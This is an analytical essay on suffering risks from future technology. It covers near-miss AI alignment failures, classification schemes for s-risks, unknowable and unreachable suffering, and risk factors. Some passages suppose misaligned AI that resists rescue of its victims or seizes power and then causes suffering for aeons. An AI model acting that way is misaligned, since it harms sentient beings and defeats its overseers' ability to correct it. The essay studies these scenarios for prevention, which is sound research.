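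That is plausible if the model learns to program from the reward. But engineers could first train an AI to plan and write code, and give it its goals later. An error in the later stage might leave its skills intact and change only what it uses them for. The contributor also notes that people who think about building an AGI have already discussed ways to stop a single wrong bit from having any effect. Such measures would help against this error but not against one nobody had thought of.

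Besides a reversed sign, DiGiovanni describes another kind of near miss, in which an AI cares about sentient minds but has a flawed conception of happiness, so it fills the universe with suffering minds. Sotala and Gloor worry about an AI that learns human values from history and gives too much weight to the wrong ones. In Victorian London, for example, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it might cause "improper" sexual dreams. An AI with similar priorities could get most human values right and still allow a great deal of pain.

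On his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik warns that because of near misses, promoting your values can sometimes make the future worse by those values. He describes a "Laffer-type curve" for alignment research, named after the economists' curve in which tax revenue rises and then falls as the tax rate increases. Early progress might mostly turn wide misses, such as paperclip maximisers, into near misses, while later progress might turn near misses into successes.

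Suppose a wide miss causes 1 unit of suffering, a near miss causes 100 and a success causes none. Research that prevents wide misses then increases expected suffering if more than one in a hundred of the wide misses it prevents become near misses rather than successes. If a near miss caused only 2 units, more than half would have to become near misses. Tomasik's warning therefore depends heavily on how much worse near misses are, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

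### Whose intention counts

DiGiovanni classifies near misses by the AI's goals, which makes them agential. This makes sense for predicting what the AI will do. Like a sadist, it would refuse a painless substitute and resist any attempt to rescue its victims, even though its engineers meant well. The engineers' intentions matter more for preventing near misses, because they would welcome a test that caught the error, whereas people who wanted a cruel AI would switch the test off.

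The opposite mismatch occurs when a dictator orders an AI to torture prisoners. The dictator wants the suffering, but the AI might care only about obeying. If only the AI's motives counted, the suffering would be classed as a by-product of obedience. It seems best to call an s-risk agential if any agent responsible for it aims at the suffering, and to record which agent does. Both the near miss and the dictator's torture are then agential, with the AI recorded as the agent in the first case and the dictator in the second.

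The AI with a flawed conception of happiness is harder to classify. If it counts smiles, and the easiest way to produce a smile happens to hurt, the suffering is a side effect, because a painless smile would meet its goal equally well. But if the state it mistakes for happiness is itself a kind of agony, the AI would be aiming at suffering without recognizing it as suffering.

### Why alignment is a separate question

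An AI is aligned, in the usual sense, if its goals match what its designers or users intend. This definition does not specify how much suffering the AI will cause.

| | Astronomical suffering | No astronomical suffering |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned AI** | It spreads factory farming through space for people who want cheap meat | It serves people who want to prevent suffering |
| **Misaligned AI** | It makes paperclips with sentient workers | It makes paperclips with workers that feel nothing |

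Sotala and Gloor describe another way an aligned AI could cause an s-risk. The AI follows its creators' instructions exactly and gives every living person control of a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. If one in ten thousand of eight billion people used that control to torture others, there would be 800,000 planets or galaxies where people were tortured.

*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (2026) divides AI-driven suffering into human misuse, uncontrolled misaligned AI, and uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values. In the last category, an AI might preserve present practices such as factory farming, or spread wild animals without regard for their suffering. The paper argues that matching an AI to society's current values "would not amount to genuine moral alignment".

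Sotala and Gloor are more hopeful, arguing that most people don't want astronomical suffering, so an aligned superintelligence should try to prevent it. DiGiovanni doubts that agents with values like most people's would avoid causing great suffering to digital minds. He adds that such agents, unlike a paperclip maximiser, might be especially keen to spread sentient life. Much of the disagreement depends on which values the AI adopts. For example, people might reject factory farming after careful thought, but an AI that copied their present behaviour would continue it.

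DiGiovanni suggests that solving only parts of the alignment problem, such as making AI systems less prone to destructive conflict, might be enough to prevent s-risks. 80,000 Hours similarly says that only some work on AI catastrophes seems directly relevant to s-risks, mainly work on how AI systems interact and on keeping design mistakes from having extremely bad results.

### S-risks in general lists of AI risks

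*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and classifies them by entity, intent and timing. The entity that causes a risk can be human, AI or "other", which includes interactions between the two. A risk is intentional if it is an "expected outcome from pursuing a goal", and unintentional if the outcome is unexpected. A risk may occur before or after developers deploy the AI.

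This definition of intent differs from the one that separates agential from incidental s-risks. A paperclip maximiser may know that the minds it simulates will suffer, but not want them to. Under the repository's definition, the risk is intentional because the maximiser expects the suffering, whereas Baumann would call it incidental. The table applies both schemes to some earlier cases.

| Case | Baumann's class | Entity | Intent |
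|---|---|---|---|
| A paperclip maximiser knows that its simulated minds suffer | incidental | AI | intentional |
| Engineers don't notice that their programs suffer | incidental | human | unintentional |
| A dictator uses AI to torture uploads | agential | human | intentional |
| A near miss, judged by the AI's goals | agential | AI | intentional |
| The same near miss, judged by the engineers' error | agential | human | unintentional |

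Slattery and colleagues allow only one answer to each question, so anyone coding a near miss would have to choose one of the last two rows or code the entity as "other". They acknowledge that assigning risks to either humans or AI simplifies cases in which both contribute. They attribute 42 percent of the risks in the collected frameworks to AI and 38 percent to humans.

Timing is also useful for classifying s-risks. If a training method works by causing pain, an AI could suffer before anyone outside the company uses it. Only 13 percent of the risks in the repository occur before deployment, compared with 62 percent afterwards.

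Slattery and colleagues also sort risks by type of harm into 24 subdomains, none of which is named after s-risks. The closest are AI welfare and rights, which appears in 3 percent of the frameworks, and multi-agent risks, which appears in 7 percent. An s-risk is defined by the amount of suffering, and the same type of harm, such as mistreatment of a sentient program, could affect one victim or a trillion. The omission is therefore understandable, since the repository doesn't record how severe or likely each risk is.

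Grey and Segerie's textbook chapter sorts AI risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and separately by severity, from harm to individuals up to existential risk. An optional note on severity describes s-risks as "a special class of existential risks". Placing them under severity makes sense because s-risks can have any of the three causes. A dictator's use of AI is misuse, a paperclip maximiser is misaligned, and an economy that rewards anxious workers is a systemic problem. But classifying all s-risks as existential excludes those that would leave most of humanity's potential intact.

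*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* claims that governance has largely overlooked large-scale suffering caused by AI, and *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* says the issue has received comparatively little attention. The repository's figures on AI welfare give these claims some support, though a framework may cover suffering under another heading, such as weapons or the concentration of power. The first paper also uses "suffering risks" more broadly than most writers on s-risks do. Its list includes workplace surveillance and addictive products, which could make millions of people miserable without causing suffering on an astronomical scale.

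## Sorting by what can be foreseen and influenced

Any list of s-risks can include only those that somebody has thought of, so Baumann separates known s-risks, which people can already conceive of, from unknown ones, which nobody has imagined and perhaps nobody alive could understand. Either kind can be incidental, agential or natural. An unknown incidental s-risk would arise through a mechanism that no one had anticipated. In an unknown agential s-risk, future agents would hurt others for reasons that have not occurred to us. We would discover an unknown natural s-risk if new insights showed that the universe, despite appearances, contains astronomical amounts of natural suffering.

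He can't give concrete scenarios for these, since describing one would make it known. Suffering subroutines were presumably an unknown s-risk in 1800, when there was no software. The natural case differs from the other two because the suffering may already exist. If researchers found that some common physical process involved pain, that pain would have existed before the discovery.

### What a class of unimagined scenarios can do

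Nobody can design a specific remedy for a danger they haven't imagined, but forecasters can allow for such dangers. The possibility of unimagined dangers is one reason Althaus and Gloor reject the forecast, mentioned earlier, of a million times as much happiness as suffering. Suppose an optimist is 99 percent confident that the future will contain 1,000,000 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and expects 500,000 units of each if that forecast is wrong. Expected happiness is then 995,000 units and expected suffering about 5,000, a ratio of about 200 to one instead of a million to one. The calculation assumes that unforeseen futures are evenly balanced between happiness and suffering. The optimist could reply that even in a future nobody had foreseen, most people would prefer happiness and try to bring it about.

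Unknown s-risks are also a reason not to focus on a single vivid scenario. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021), Baumann notes that someone who believes the worst futures account for most expected suffering could still decline to focus on a particular one, because doing so overlooks ways things could go wrong that nobody has thought of.

How much this matters depends on k, the share of expected suffering that comes from known s-risks. A project that removes a fraction f of the suffering from known s-risks prevents kf of the total, while a measure that reduces every s-risk by a fraction g prevents g of the total. A project that removes a fifth of the known suffering prevents 18 percent of the total if k is 90 percent, which few general measures could match, but only 2 percent if k is 10 percent.

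No one can check how a general measure affects dangers nobody has imagined. DiGiovanni warns that broad approaches affect many things at once and could backfire, whereas targeted ones change a few factors that people can understand fairly well. But targeted approaches rely on a specific model that may leave out something crucial. A low k therefore weakens the case for targeted work but doesn't show that any particular broad measure helps.

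*Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* (Baum, 2015) compares two general responses to threats: lowering their probability and increasing resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. Its example of Venice during the Black Death suggests that both can work against some unknown threats, but its examples of AI and extraterrestrials suggest that resilience may help less in those cases. Resilience would probably be a poor defence against s-risks too, because a civilisation can't recover from a regime or an AI that nobody can remove.

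In *AI alignment researchers may have a comparative advantage in reducing s-risks*, Gloor suggests that people can influence futures nobody can forecast in detail by shaping the goals of the next powerful agents. Agents keep pursuing their objectives in a wide range of circumstances, so shaping those goals may have a fairly dependable effect on what happens much later. For example, an AI that cared about all suffering could respond to kinds its makers had never imagined, provided they had got its goals right.

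### The limits of reachable space

Baumann calls an s-risk influenceable if people could in principle do something to prevent it, however hard that may be in practice. All his examples are influenceable except one, which is suffering in a part of the universe that nobody from Earth can reach.

Such parts exist because the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Suppose distances between remote galaxies double at regular intervals, and light leaving Earth now crosses 10 units of today's map in the first interval. In the second interval those galaxies are twice as far apart, so the light crosses only 5 of today's units, then 2.5 in the third, and so on. The total approaches 20 units but never exceeds it. More generally, the limit is c∫dt/a(t), taken from now to the end of the universe, where c is the speed of light and a(t) is the size of the universe at time t compared with today. A ship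 travelling at half the speed of light would get half as far, to 10 units, and could choose from only about an eighth as many galaxies, because volume increases with the cube of distance.

Astronomers call this limit the event horizon. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts it at a redshift of about 1.8, so light from galaxies at that distance reaches us stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it. Telescopes show them as they were long ago, but no signal sent today will ever reach them. Heyl points out in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* that the horizon limiting what we can observe in future also limits where we can go. The one possible exception, mentioned earlier, is that on some theories of rational choice, correlated decisions may matter even beyond the horizon.

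Timing, as well as distance, can put suffering beyond anyone's influence. Some s-risks may require action long before the suffering begins. If an AI with fixed goals and no effective opponents tortured people on Earth, its victims would be as far beyond help as those in a galaxy too distant to reach. An s-risk that can be influenced now may therefore be impossible to influence in a hundred years. "Possible in principle" doesn't specify who would have to act or when. The most useful reading is that people alive today, or successors they can influence, still have a chance to prevent the suffering.

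### Whether unreachable suffering is an s-risk

The definitions give different answers for astronomical suffering that nobody from Earth can ever affect.

| Definition | Is it an s-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Althaus and Gloor, earlier wording | yes | only the amount of suffering matters |
| Daniel, Sotala and Gloor, and Baumann's book | yes, if severe | no condition about influence |
| Baumann, typology | yes | he names the class "non-influenceable" |
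| Althaus and Gloor, current wording | yes, read literally | "action-relevant" restricts only the comparison |
| Gloor, later version | yes, if a large enough share of expected suffering | the test measures expected scope, not whether anyone can help |
| LessWrong, 2025 copy | only if it begins in the far future | the risk is of the "creation" of suffering |
| Grey and Segerie | no | it leaves humanity's potential intact, so it isn't an existential risk |

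Several sources make the problem worse by dropping a restriction from the current wording. *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017), the page with Daniel's talk and Gloor's post all compare a risk with "expected future suffering" rather than only with action-relevant suffering. If most future suffering is beyond what people can foresee or influence, that part easily counts as significant, and everything people could prevent may be too small to count.

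That is the opposite of what the revision was meant to do. Gloor explains that he and his colleagues changed the definition partly because applying the term to things that aren't a plausible practical priority, even for people focused on suffering, could make s-risks in general seem unimportant. They also changed it because readers disliked a definition that could apply to a galaxy-wide utopia with occasional headaches, as if the whole utopia ought to be prevented. Counting only action-relevant suffering, both in what is assessed and in what it is compared with, would serve the first purpose better. Baumann's separate label is a reasonable alternative, as long as nobody includes the unreachable cases when arguing that s-risks deserve attention.

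### Risk factors

Some conditions make s-risks more likely or more severe without being s-risks themselves. Baumann's *Risk factors for s-risks* (2019), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, borrows the idea of a risk factor from disaster prevention. Inadequate government doesn't cause an earthquake, but it can obstruct the rescue and so increase the damage. He lists four factors for s-risks:

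- advanced technology, especially the ability to settle space or to run detailed simulations
- a lack of effort to prevent s-risks, because powerful actors are unaware of them, are racing one another, or don't care
- inadequate security and law enforcement against those who want to do harm
- values that diverge sharply, combined with hostility between the groups that hold them

A factor is not itself an s-risk. Settling space, the first factor, would multiply the number of sentient beings, but all of them might be happy. Knutsson adds that something can be a factor for s-risks without being harmful overall.

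A factor can also raise one kind of s-risk without raising another. Baumann says that indifference makes incidental and natural s-risks worse, but he is unsure about agential ones, which more compassion might increase. One possible reason is that threatening to hurt digital minds works only against someone who cares about them. His third factor, strong defences, has a similar complication. Strong defences can keep distant powers from attacking one another, but then nobody can stop one of them from torturing people in its own territory.

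War can be a risk factor, an s-risk, or both. Knutsson lists conflict among the risk factors, while Baumann writes that large-scale warfare might amount to an s-risk. A war between two countries on Earth could be a risk factor because it hardened attitudes for generations, even if it caused far too little suffering to be an s-risk. If a war caused astronomical suffering, it would be an s-risk and could also make later s-risks more likely.

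Baumann guesses that a world with all four factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with only one, because good conditions in one area can partly make up for bad ones elsewhere. If each factor multiplied expected suffering by the same number x, four factors would be x³ times as bad as one, which is more than four times as bad if x is above about 1.6.

Multiplying factors in this way also affects how much of the suffering is concentrated in the worst futures. In his article on worst-case outcomes, Baumann thinks it plausible to treat the amount of future suffering as the product of many independent factors. This gives a log-normal distribution, in which most futures contain fairly similar amounts of suffering and a few are far worse. Its spread depends on a parameter, σ. He measures inequality between futures with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is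 0 if all futures contain equal suffering and close to 1 if almost all the suffering is in a few of them. The last column is calculated from the same distribution.

| σ | About one future in six is worse than the median by at least | Gini coefficient | Share of expected suffering in the worst 1 percent of futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.52 | 9 percent |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 0.84 | 37 percent |
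| 3 | 20 times | 0.97 | 75 percent |

The worst 1 percent of futures contain more than half of expected suffering only if σ is above about 2.3. Nobody knows its value. Baumann finds the arguments for extreme dominance fairly weak and suggests devoting a significant share of resources to the worst cases and the rest to other outcomes.

### Events and diffuse causes

The word "event" suits some catastrophes better than others. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) observe in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* that researchers often describe existential risks in terms of relatively singular origin events and concrete pathways of harm. An asteroid strike fits that pattern, but factory farming doesn't because it is a lasting practice, though some writers on s-risks also call it an event.

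DiGiovanni's discussion of "persistent states" suggests a way to keep the word "event". A persistent state is a condition of the world that lasts for a very long time once entered, and the event could be the entry into it. An AI might seize power in a week and then cause suffering for a billion years, but people trying to prevent that suffering would only need to foresee the takeover. Persistent states are part of DiGiovanni's answer to the problem of cluelessness, the worry that nobody can tell which present actions will make the distant future better. He grants that it may be very hard to tell which states are prone to s-risks, or to stop civilisation from gradually drifting into a bad one. If civilisation does drift into one, there may be no moment of entry to prevent.

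DiGiovanni's assumption that a few factors cause much of future suffering concerns causes, whereas the table above concerns futures. Baumann distinguishes the two in a footnote but expects them to occur together. They don't have to, since the worst 1 percent of futures could contain most of the expected suffering even if each had ten thousand separate causes of misery.

A very uneven distribution also doesn't guarantee that the main causes are few. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* illustrates this with the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts. The word "the" accounts for about 7 percent of the text, and just 0.27 percent of the different words account for half of it, but that 0.27 percent is 135 words. A plan to prevent 135 different sources of suffering would not be narrow.

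Present-day suffering gives DiGiovanni's assumption mixed support. He gives factory farming as an example of a single large cause, but Baumann finds it unclear whether factory farming is by far the largest source even of the suffering that humans cause now, given industrial fishing, insect farming and the animals that people harm by accident.

Suppose future suffering is astronomical but comes from 10,000 unrelated and lasting causes, each responsible for 0.01 percent of it. This whole future is an s-risk if the term means a scenario or an outcome, as it does for Baumann and for Sotala and Gloor. But it contains no s-risk if the term means an event that accounts for a significant share of expected suffering, even though the amount of suffering is the same.

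Risk factors would then be a better subject for research than s-risks. If indifference doubled the suffering from every one of the 10,000 causes, ending it would halve the total, while eliminating one cause would remove only 0.01 percent. If the causes had no factor in common either, each would need its own remedy, and work on s-risks would look much like ordinary charity.
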